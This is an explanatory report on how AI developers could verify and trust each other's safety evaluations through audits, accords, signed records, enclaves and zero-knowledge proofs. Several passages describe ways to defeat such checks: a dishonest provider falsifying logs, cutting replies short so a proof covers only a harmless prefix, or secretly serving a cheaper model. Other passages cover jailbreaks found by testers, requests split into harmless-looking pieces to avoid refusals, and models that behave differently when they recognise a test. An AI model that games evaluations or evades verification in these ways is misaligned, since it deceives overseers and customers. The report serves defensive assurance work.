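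As reported, their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In the chain above, it would both write the standard and do the accreditor's work, which would give B two of the things it lacks. But the companies had not set out any enforcement powers when Stan wrote in late September, and the reported plan does not mention requiring members to accept certificates from approved auditors. If A's auditor passed A's model, B could still insist on its own tests.

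### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The accord has no legal force, imposes no penalties and creates no government certification, though Trump called it morally binding.

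The companies committed to having their controls audited, and they can do that without an outside test of the model. An auditor could confirm that A monitors its model for attempts to hack other systems, and that staff respond to every alarm, without measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests. Such an audit would give B much the same kind of assurance as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though perhaps based on closer inspection.

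The deadlines for hiring an auditor (31 December 2026) and for setting minimum control standards (31 January 2027) come from a White House meeting on 3 December. Each company is also to form its internal team and announce a process for its controls by the end of December, and Reuters reports that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The order is odd because a company may hire an auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards that the auditor will check. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies can both comply with different minimums.

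Signatories plan to meet regularly and develop common standards. For now, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Desai objects that it also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm certified Anthropic and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but her description of the text is accurate.

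The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the same freedom as a strength. A company can pick an auditor with the right technical knowledge without waiting for a government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise. This may be a good way to start audits quickly, but it works less well for acceptance, since B would have to investigate A's choice of auditor before relying on the report.

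None of the proposals covers every step that B needs.

| Step | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The body writes test protocols | The body writes standards for tests before release | Each company sets its own minimum for controls; common standards may follow |
| Competence of the assessor | The body hires its own experts | The body certifies outside auditors | No requirements |
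| Test | The body tests the model, with government help on security | Unclear who tests | An auditor of the company's choice checks its controls |
| Certificate | Approval could become a condition of US distribution | No details | None |
| Acceptance by other developers | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even if A and B shared an auditor, B would need to know how far the auditor had relied on A's own account. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

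At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, they have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

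In an audit at the lowest level, the laboratory might confirm that a model complied with 20 of 500 requests but take A's word that the model it tested was the version on sale. At a higher level, the laboratory would check that itself. But even the best audits now available might not catch A if it set out to deceive its auditor, so B cannot yet leave the question of A's honesty entirely to an assessor.

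Brundage and colleagues also argue that testing models one by one isn't enough, because a company's risks depend on its computing hardware and management as well as its models, and a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Audits of the whole company would suit developers who coordinate releases, but a customer in B's position needs a narrower result about the system it will connect to.

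Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, where they can see more than a customer can. Anthropic has hosted evaluators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so the two companies already share an assessor. But METR does not appear to assess them against a common standard with a pass mark, and neither company appears to have said that it will accept METR's findings at the other.

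The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum terms for an evaluator's independence, its access to the system and its openness about how it did the evaluation. If A's evaluator worked on those terms, B has some reason to believe that A did not shape the findings. AEF-1 doesn't set a limit that a model must meet, and following it does not make an evaluator accredited.

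### State laws on audits

From 2028, an Illinois law called SB 315 will require the AI developers it covers to have annual independent audits. If the law covers developer A, developer B may find the result of A's audit informative, but B's own obligations stay the same. If B is also covered, it needs its own audit.

California's SB 813 came closer to giving a certificate legal weight. Under an early version from 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems, and the developer of a certified system would have had some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. The certificate would have been valuable to A, but it would not have excused B from testing a product B had built on A's model.

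AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. B could have checked whether A's auditor was enrolled, but enrolment is a much weaker check than accreditation. None of the three measures makes one developer's audit a substitute for another's.

### Who pays the assessor

Critics of an industry-funded body point to FINRA's record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises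 lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that should have had the label.

A watchdog that never failed anybody would leave a developer relying on its certificates worse off than having no watchdog, because without a certificate the developer would know that it had to run its own tests.

Hassabis asks the companies to pay because, he argues, the body needs a great deal of money to attract technical talent and buy computing power for large-scale tests, which he says would "likely mostly come from industry". The payment method also matters, because an assessor that A hires directly may lose A's business if it fails A's model. If every developer instead pays a fixed levy to a common body, no single company can punish the body for one bad result, although the companies together can still cut its budget.

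Government oversight would help with that, but the Standards Authority has lost it. FINRA still attracts these complaints even though it answers to the SEC. The planned authority would depend on the industry for money and have no public regulator above it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who directs the safety non-profit LawZero, wants a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules and independent audits of companies' compliance.

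Individual assessors have the same conflict of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that audits controls it helped to design, or that agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers may read its favourable report as a verdict on the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin and to submit their work to independent review. Embedded evaluators also face pressure because they may not be invited back if they embarrass their host.

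Brundage and colleagues go further. They recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though these rules would restrict auditors as well as developers.

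### Too few assessors, and the danger of having only one

Few people can do this work. Testing a frontier model takes knowledge of how models behave and how attackers use them, while auditing a company takes experience with internal controls and evidence. Desai notes that neither kind of expert is automatically qualified to do both. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or subcontract, and they want an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialists. They list growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems.

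The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors makes the shortage more pressing. An assessor who is short of time will rely more on the developer's own tests, so B may simply receive A's 4% figure signed by the assessor.

Scarce assessors are also expensive, which would hurt small developers most. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. If the large companies write the standard, they will probably make it suit the way they already test, and a small company with a safe model could then be unable to afford to prove that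 it is safe.

A single assessor's mistakes also affect every developer that relies on it. Suppose a new jailbreak technique works on six developers' models, and any one tester has a 20% chance of missing it. If six testers check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 1 in 15,000. If everyone relies on one assessor, the chance is 20%, and a miss means all six models go on sale with certificates. Real testers copy each other's methods, so the true difference is smaller, but one assessor is still more likely to miss the problem than all six testers are. Developers who know exactly what the assessor looks for may also train their models to pass its tests.

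The usual remedy is to have several accredited laboratories work to one standard. That spreads the work and makes it harder for one company to capture the assessor, but the blind spot remains if the standard requires every laboratory to run the same 500 requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. But if each laboratory does so, 4% from one may not mean the same as 4% from another, and B loses the comparison that made the certificate useful. A workable standard would probably need both a common set of tests for comparison and time reserved for each laboratory to devise its own attacks.

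## The view that only cryptographically checkable records should be accepted

B has to trust someone's report of the 4%, whether it relies on A directly or on a laboratory they share. To avoid this, some researchers think B should accept a safety result only if it comes with a record that B can check mathematically, and should give no weight to A's reputation.

The main reason for this view is that false results are easy to produce. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a dishonest developer can invent a score, and that outsiders who lack the weights often cannot repeat the test. Even a true score may not help B, because a provider can save money by serving a different model from the one it advertised. A basic audit does not solve this problem, because the auditor takes A's word for which model is on sale.

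A checkable record would also help small developers, because an unknown start-up could offer the same proof as Google without paying an assessor to vouch for it. A court could also check the record years later. Laboratories that agreed to slow down together might need such evidence most. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, developers and governments could eventually want technical means of showing each other that they have limited high-risk work.

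### Building and checking a signed record

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one number in a model's weights gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to recover a model's weights from their hash. A can therefore publish the hash of its weights and keep the weights secret.

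A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the secret key to compute the signature and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signer signed exactly this document. If somebody changes a figure afterwards, the check fails.

With these two tools, A can build a record of its test in six steps.

1. A hashes the weights of the version it released on 1 March.
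2. A hashes the test, which consists of the 500 requests, the program that sends them and the judge model that marks the answers.
3. A writes down the settings: its standard instructions, no tools, input filter off, one attempt per request.
4. A saves every request, answer and mark in a log during the test, and then hashes the log.
5. A adds the result, 20 of 500, and the date.
6. A signs the whole record and enters its hash in a public register that allows additions but no deletions, so that it cannot quietly replace the record later.

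A can send the log to B in confidence, or show only part of it. If A hashes the entries in a tree structure, it can reveal 50 answers that B chooses, and B can confirm that they belong to the original log without seeing the other 450.

B then checks the record in this order, and rejects it at the first failure.

1. B checks the signature against A's public key before it reads anything else.
2. B checks the date. An old record may be genuine and still hide a newer, worse one.
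3. B reads the test, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. It also checks that the settings suit its own purpose.
4. B hashes the log and counts the failures itself.
5. B compares the hash of the weights with the model it is going to use. This is the hardest step, because B usually reaches A's model over the internet and never sees the weights.

B also needs to fix in advance which hashes it will accept. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a way to do this for public agencies that use a model to score grant applications. Before scoring begins, the agency signs a list of the approved hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt and software, and enters the list in a public register, so the agency cannot later redefine the correct configuration to match what it did. B could publish a similar list of the tests it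 accepts.

All this takes almost no resources, but A could still write a false log, hash it and sign it, and every check except perhaps the last would succeed. With its report *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026), a company published hashes of 41 result files but deliberately left out its method and configuration. Readers could later use the hashes to confirm that the files had not changed, but not that the results were sound.

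Even signing results is not standard practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none cryptographically signs its results.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. Other software on the machine, including the owner's, should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation too, although a machine signs it.

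*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run safety tests when the developer and the tester do not trust each other. Both first check the hardware's statement about the program in the enclave. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result and a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. This record goes into a public register. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave loads the weights, compares their hash with the registered one, and stops if they differ.

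The hardware attests only to the hash of the program, so B has to know what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura 2026) calls a hash "just an identifier" and requires the auditing program to be public, so that the receiver can compute the expected hash independently. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, but the design also allows for model weights.

With an enclave, B could supply the 500 requests itself without showing them to A, so A could not prepare for them. B would learn the score without receiving the weights, and the requests that got past A's refusals would stay out of public view.

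The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built is slow. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. On one test, it produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). On a general-knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the uncompressed version 58.9%. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second and the GPU 202. At those speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

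The paper puts the cost of inference in an enclave at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to bring the overhead down to about five times. They also noted that such GPUs could not yet work together on one model, which rules out the largest models.

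### Proving the result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets A convince B that a computation gave a given result without revealing A's secret inputs. A first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that commits A to one set of weights. A then runs the model and expresses every step of the arithmetic as equations. The proof shows that A knows weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations. B can check the proof with much less work than running the model, and need not trust a chip maker.

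South and colleagues proposed attaching such a proof to every answer in a test and bundling the proofs into one evaluation record. In 2024 they could do this only for very small models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Each token needed its own proof, so 500 answers of 200 tokens would have taken almost nine years on one machine, though several machines could have shared the work.

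In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. At that rate, proving 500 conversations of 1,024 tokens each would take under 80 minutes, though B would have to download more than nine gigabytes of proofs. The proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, which is practical for a test of 500 requests but not for every message a customer sends.

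Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve, including proving that somebody ran a safety analysis on a particular model. It also reports that FlashProve covers only conversations of up to 1,024 tokens and hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

In FlashProve's default setting, a proof covers only one token of the reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. But Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In a refusal test, if A's model starts with a harmless paragraph and then gives dangerous instructions, A could cut the reply after the paragraph and have a valid proof of a harmless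 answer.

Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and conversations of up to 16,384 tokens. But an observer could reconstruct the model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. In Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the values at the boundaries of every piece of the computation before the pieces it must prove are chosen. With Llama-2-70B, the prover had to prove five pieces out of 163. If A had swapped in a different model, almost any piece would expose it. If A had falsified one piece in the middle, it would have escaped detection about 97% of the time or more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling, and its proofs take about 12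 milliseconds to check. For comparison, it also reports timings for zkLLM, an older system that proves the full computation.

| Source of the figures | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | 2.7 seconds | Very small models only |
| *Towards Verifiable AI*, timing zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 2.4 seconds | Approximates some of the model's functions |
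| Help Net Security, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 17 seconds | Short conversations |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Does not hide the weights |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds | Proves only a sample |

The hardware differs from row to row, so the times are only a rough measure of progress. *Maverick* (2026) avoids proofs by having the customer's computer check the server's arithmetic as it runs. For Llama 4, the customer has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data, compared with about 400 gigabytes for the weights.

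### A draft format for stating what outsiders can check

B also needs to know how much of A's system can be checked. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), all at Google, propose a standard way for a company to state this, the Transparency Metadata Interchange Format (TMIF), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The current version, dated 16 September 2026, is an individual draft with no formal standing and expires on 20 March 2027.

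In a TMIF document, A would list the components of its system, the threats it guards against and the evidence for each protection. It would give each protection a level from 1 to 5.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program's hash is in a public register that nobody can secretly alter |
| 2 | Outsiders can also run the program in a test environment |
| 3 | The full source code is public |
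| 4 | Outsiders can also rebuild the same program from the source code |
| 5 | There is a machine-checked mathematical proof |

The system's overall level is the lowest level given in the document. In the draft's example, a service has level 4 for encrypting data in transit and level 2 for preventing changes to its code, so its overall level is 2. The June 2026 version required a public program even at level 1. In the September version, the evidence for level 1 is a registered hash, which a company could provide while keeping its software secret.

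The format has rules against forged and outdated claims. A must sign the document, and the checker must verify the signature before reading the contents. Each document needs an expiry date. For live checks, the draft recommends that the checker send a random number for A to include in the signed reply, which shows that A didn't reuse an old reply.

TMIF would help B with only part of its problem. It covers privacy and security, mainly how a system handles people's data. It has no dedicated field for a safety test result, though A could put one in the extensions field. A also sets its own levels, so B would have to either get an evaluator to confirm them or check the linked evidence itself.

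### When two companies' agents meet

Suppose B's purchasing agent is about to negotiate with A's sales agent. B's agent sends a random number, and A's agent returns a hardware-signed statement containing that number and the hashes of its software, weights and instructions. A's agent also sends a link to the registered test record for those weights. B's agent could conclude that it is dealing with a program that A's hardware has just identified, and that the program is running a model that complied with 4% of the harmful requests on a stated test.

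An impostor could forward a genuine statement from A's real agent and then negotiate in that agent's place. To prevent this, Laurie and colleagues require systems to tie the statement to the particular connection, for example by including the connection's public key in what the hardware signs.

Two agents might also share a neutral model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), each party submits private information to a model inside an enclave. One attestation identifies the model, another fixes the inputs before the computation begins, and a third ties the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. B could submit the most it will pay and A the least it will accept, and both could confirm that the model had used those figures without either having to show its figure to the other.

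Agents could also keep checkable records of their actions. In an experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a security chip signed a hash of the outcome in an agent's action record, together with a fresh random number from the checker. The action record was synthetic and the chip recorded a placeholder for the model's hash, so the experiment tested only the link between an outcome and a machine's state.

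These statements do not show whether A's agent will bargain honestly. The hash of A's instructions shows that they have not changed, but not whether they include an order to mislead buyers. The hash also cannot show what A has authorised the agent to agree to. For that, A would have to sign a separate statement of the agent's powers, and B would rely on it because it would bind A, much as with a human sales representative.

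### A sound record of a weak test

If A's 500 requests are too easy, a perfect proof shows only that A's model passed an easy test. South and colleagues concede that a verifiable evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Imamura leaves the receiver to judge the quality of the auditing tools.

Checkable records don't prevent selective reporting either, so Imamura recommends that receivers specify the tests they require. A public register could also help if the enclave had to enter each test before it began, because B would then see any test with no result. A could still run tests on its own machines first and train its model on any test it knew in advance. B would do better to keep its requests secret until the enclave runs them.

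### A sound record of a different system

The test record covers certain weights, so B must check whether the service it uses runs them. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the provider to prove which model produced selected replies. If A secretly sends 5% of B's requests to a cheaper model and B challenges 100 replies at random, B has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one reply from the cheaper model. For this to work, A must save the evidence for every reply before it knows which ones B will challenge.

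At present, an honest company might fail such a challenge. FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually use different arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A looser rule would let honest replies pass but give B less assurance.

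Solberg answers that the company should serve customers the whole-number model itself. This reduces quality somewhat. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B made the same top choice as the original at 86.3% of positions, and two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If A isn't willing to serve that version, its proven 4% applies to a closely related model, not the one B's customers use.

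Safeguards outside the model are another gap. A proof about the weights does not show B whether A's input filter is on. An enclave can show this if the filter runs inside it, because the hardware then hashes the filter with the rest of the program. Each later change to the filter would produce a new hash. Extending mathematical proofs to the whole service is harder. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to prove that a provider used the advertised model, hidden prompt and reasoning budget, without requiring the provider to change how it serves customers. But one of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the abstract leaves part of the argument for secrecy open.

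### Trust that remains

With an enclave, B has to trust the hardware company instead of A. Laurie and colleagues warn that common server enclaves mainly protect against other software and may not withstand physical tampering, such as tapping the connection to the machine's memory. If A runs the enclave in its own data centre, A is best placed to tamper with it. The two companies could use a neutral data centre instead. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that B can choose which manufacturer to trust, but then a flaw in any of that hardware could leak A's weights.

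Mathematical proofs depend on software that may have bugs. The FlashProve team used a proof-checking program to verify the protocol's security, but Help Net Security reports that this check does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match. Someone still has to compare them by hand.

Much safety testing also cannot run inside an enclave or be turned into equations. An expert who spends three weeks looking for ways past A's safeguards adjusts their approach based on what each attempt reveals, and people have to judge whether the 20 harmful answers would really help a criminal. A cryptographic record can show what the expert typed and how the model replied, but B has to rely on the expert's judgement to interpret it. If B accepted only records it could check mathematically, it would have to ignore that judgement. B could instead demand a checkable record for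 the automated tests and a signed report from a named expert for the rest.

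## The view that every developer must test again

A signed record or a mathematical proof can establish that A's model complied with 20 of 500 requests on a stated day, but B may still have learned little about its own product. Safety depends on who uses a system, with what tools and for what purpose, and all three differ between A's test and B's product. On this view, the 4% rate applies only to A's set-up, and B has to test again in its own.

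### Why the setting matters

The best-known statement of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The email may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to open the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

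Suppose B sells a tool that writes marketing emails. A's 500 requests might include 30 that openly ask for phishing emails, and A's model might refuse all 30. But a criminal using B's tool would ask for a friendly reminder about a deadline, and the model would write it without any safeguard failing. A's figure would be accurate but almost useless to B in this case. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about synthetic biology, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

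The same answer can also be safe for one user and harmful to another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and financial advice. A judge model scored each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers' average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, it stayed at 5 or 6. Adding the details that people said they would normally tell a chatbot did not close the gap. The researchers had not validated the judge model against human experts at scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores dropped for all three models and both subjects. If A scored its model's advice for an average user and B runs a debt advice service, A's score will probably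 be too favourable.

Agents add further differences. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and argues that agents often fail because of how their planner, memory, tools and users interact, so good results for each part don't ensure a good result for the whole. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that most failures happen under everyday conditions, so tests should include ordinary ambiguous instructions as well as attacks. A's list of harmful requests contains no such instructions.

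B also has to know what A tested before it can tell what differs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme (covertly pursue its own aims). The outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They inferred that DeepMind's employees might use the model, but did not learn which teams would use it or for what. A customer reading a short summary would probably learn no more than the reviewers did.

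### Whether anything transfers

Professional model testers share much of this doubt. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation at each step.

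These remarks could support the strong claim that a result from one setting has no bearing on another, or only the weaker claim that B should not rely on a result in a new setting until someone has checked it there.

The strong claim, that no test results transfer to other settings, would make B's own tests useless too. B tests before launch, with requests its staff wrote, and has to assume that the results are some guide to how the product will behave with real customers. Nobody quoted here makes that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say that attacking models to find weaknesses is useful but that safety work has to look beyond the model. Mallen told NPR that findings can be very meaningful, and that there is now strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about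 safety.

Even the weak claim has exceptions. Some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual images of children as an example. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements are unhelpful. If A shows that its model refuses to produce such content, B has less reason to repeat the whole test, because it wants to know the same thing. B should still check a few requests in its own product, because a new harness can weaken refusals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests that models may learn to behave safely mainly in the format used in training and testing.

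### Evidence of danger travels better than evidence of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools, further training or a different approach.

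A developer can sometimes rely on another organization's evidence that a model is dangerous, as a test of Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The three successes matter despite the seven failures, because an attacker can keep trying. Another developer that planned to offer this model could accept AISI's finding that it can attack a small, weakly defended network. Repeating the test might even mislead the developer, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time fails ten times in a row about 3% of the time.

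Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from 2024, instead underestimated a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, and Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated Meta's test and got 0.02. Meta had required the model to read a whole program and reply immediately with a single string, without reasoning. Glazunov and Brand then gave it room to reason, a debugger, a way to run Python code and an automatic check on its answers. With these changes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt at each problem and 1.00 with ten.

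Meta had reported its figure honestly, and an independent repeat roughly agreed with it. A developer that repeated the test exactly as Meta ran it would have drawn the same wrong conclusion about the model's ability. The new tools helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo only slightly, raising its score from 0.01 to 0.04 with one attempt, so no fixed correction would have worked for every model.

A test that finds no danger also stops being reliable evidence when the model changes. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking such equipment. About a month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts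 and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### Where evidence of danger falls short

A developer can fix a weakness after someone reports it. AISI's experts spent six hours finding a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that a configuration problem then prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's patch. Someone reading AISI's finding later could not tell whether the jailbreak still worked. Findings about safeguards probably go out of date sooner than findings about a model's abilities, because a company can change a filter overnight without retraining the model.

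What a demonstration shows also depends on its conditions. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't establish that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. AISI's tests also don't necessarily reflect what the public can get from a model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. B can accept that the underlying model has an ability and still need to find out whether its own customers could use it.

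Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Glazunov and Brand found that some of the memory-corruption problems in Meta's test had an unintended, much easier solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

### When a clean result deserves weight

A clean result can be good evidence if the danger would have been easy to see. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses: that the true failure rate is a worrying *p*₁, or that it is a lower, acceptable *p*₀. If *n* independent requests produce no failures, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by

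[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

With 520 requests and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this comes to about 0.07, so the clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it comes to 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A single failure would then be stronger evidence than a clean result, though it would multiply the odds of the higher rate by only about 1.5. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time. B can therefore give A's clean result real weight for common failures, but not for a rare catastrophe.

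Expert attacks need different treatment because each attempt builds on the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. To judge a failed campaign, B needs to know how often the same testers succeed against a model known to have the dangerous ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. In her illustration, testers succeed in 90% of campaigns against dangerous models and 10% against acceptable ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. If they instead succeed in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report their testers' success rate. The calculation overstates the evidence if the tested model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result.

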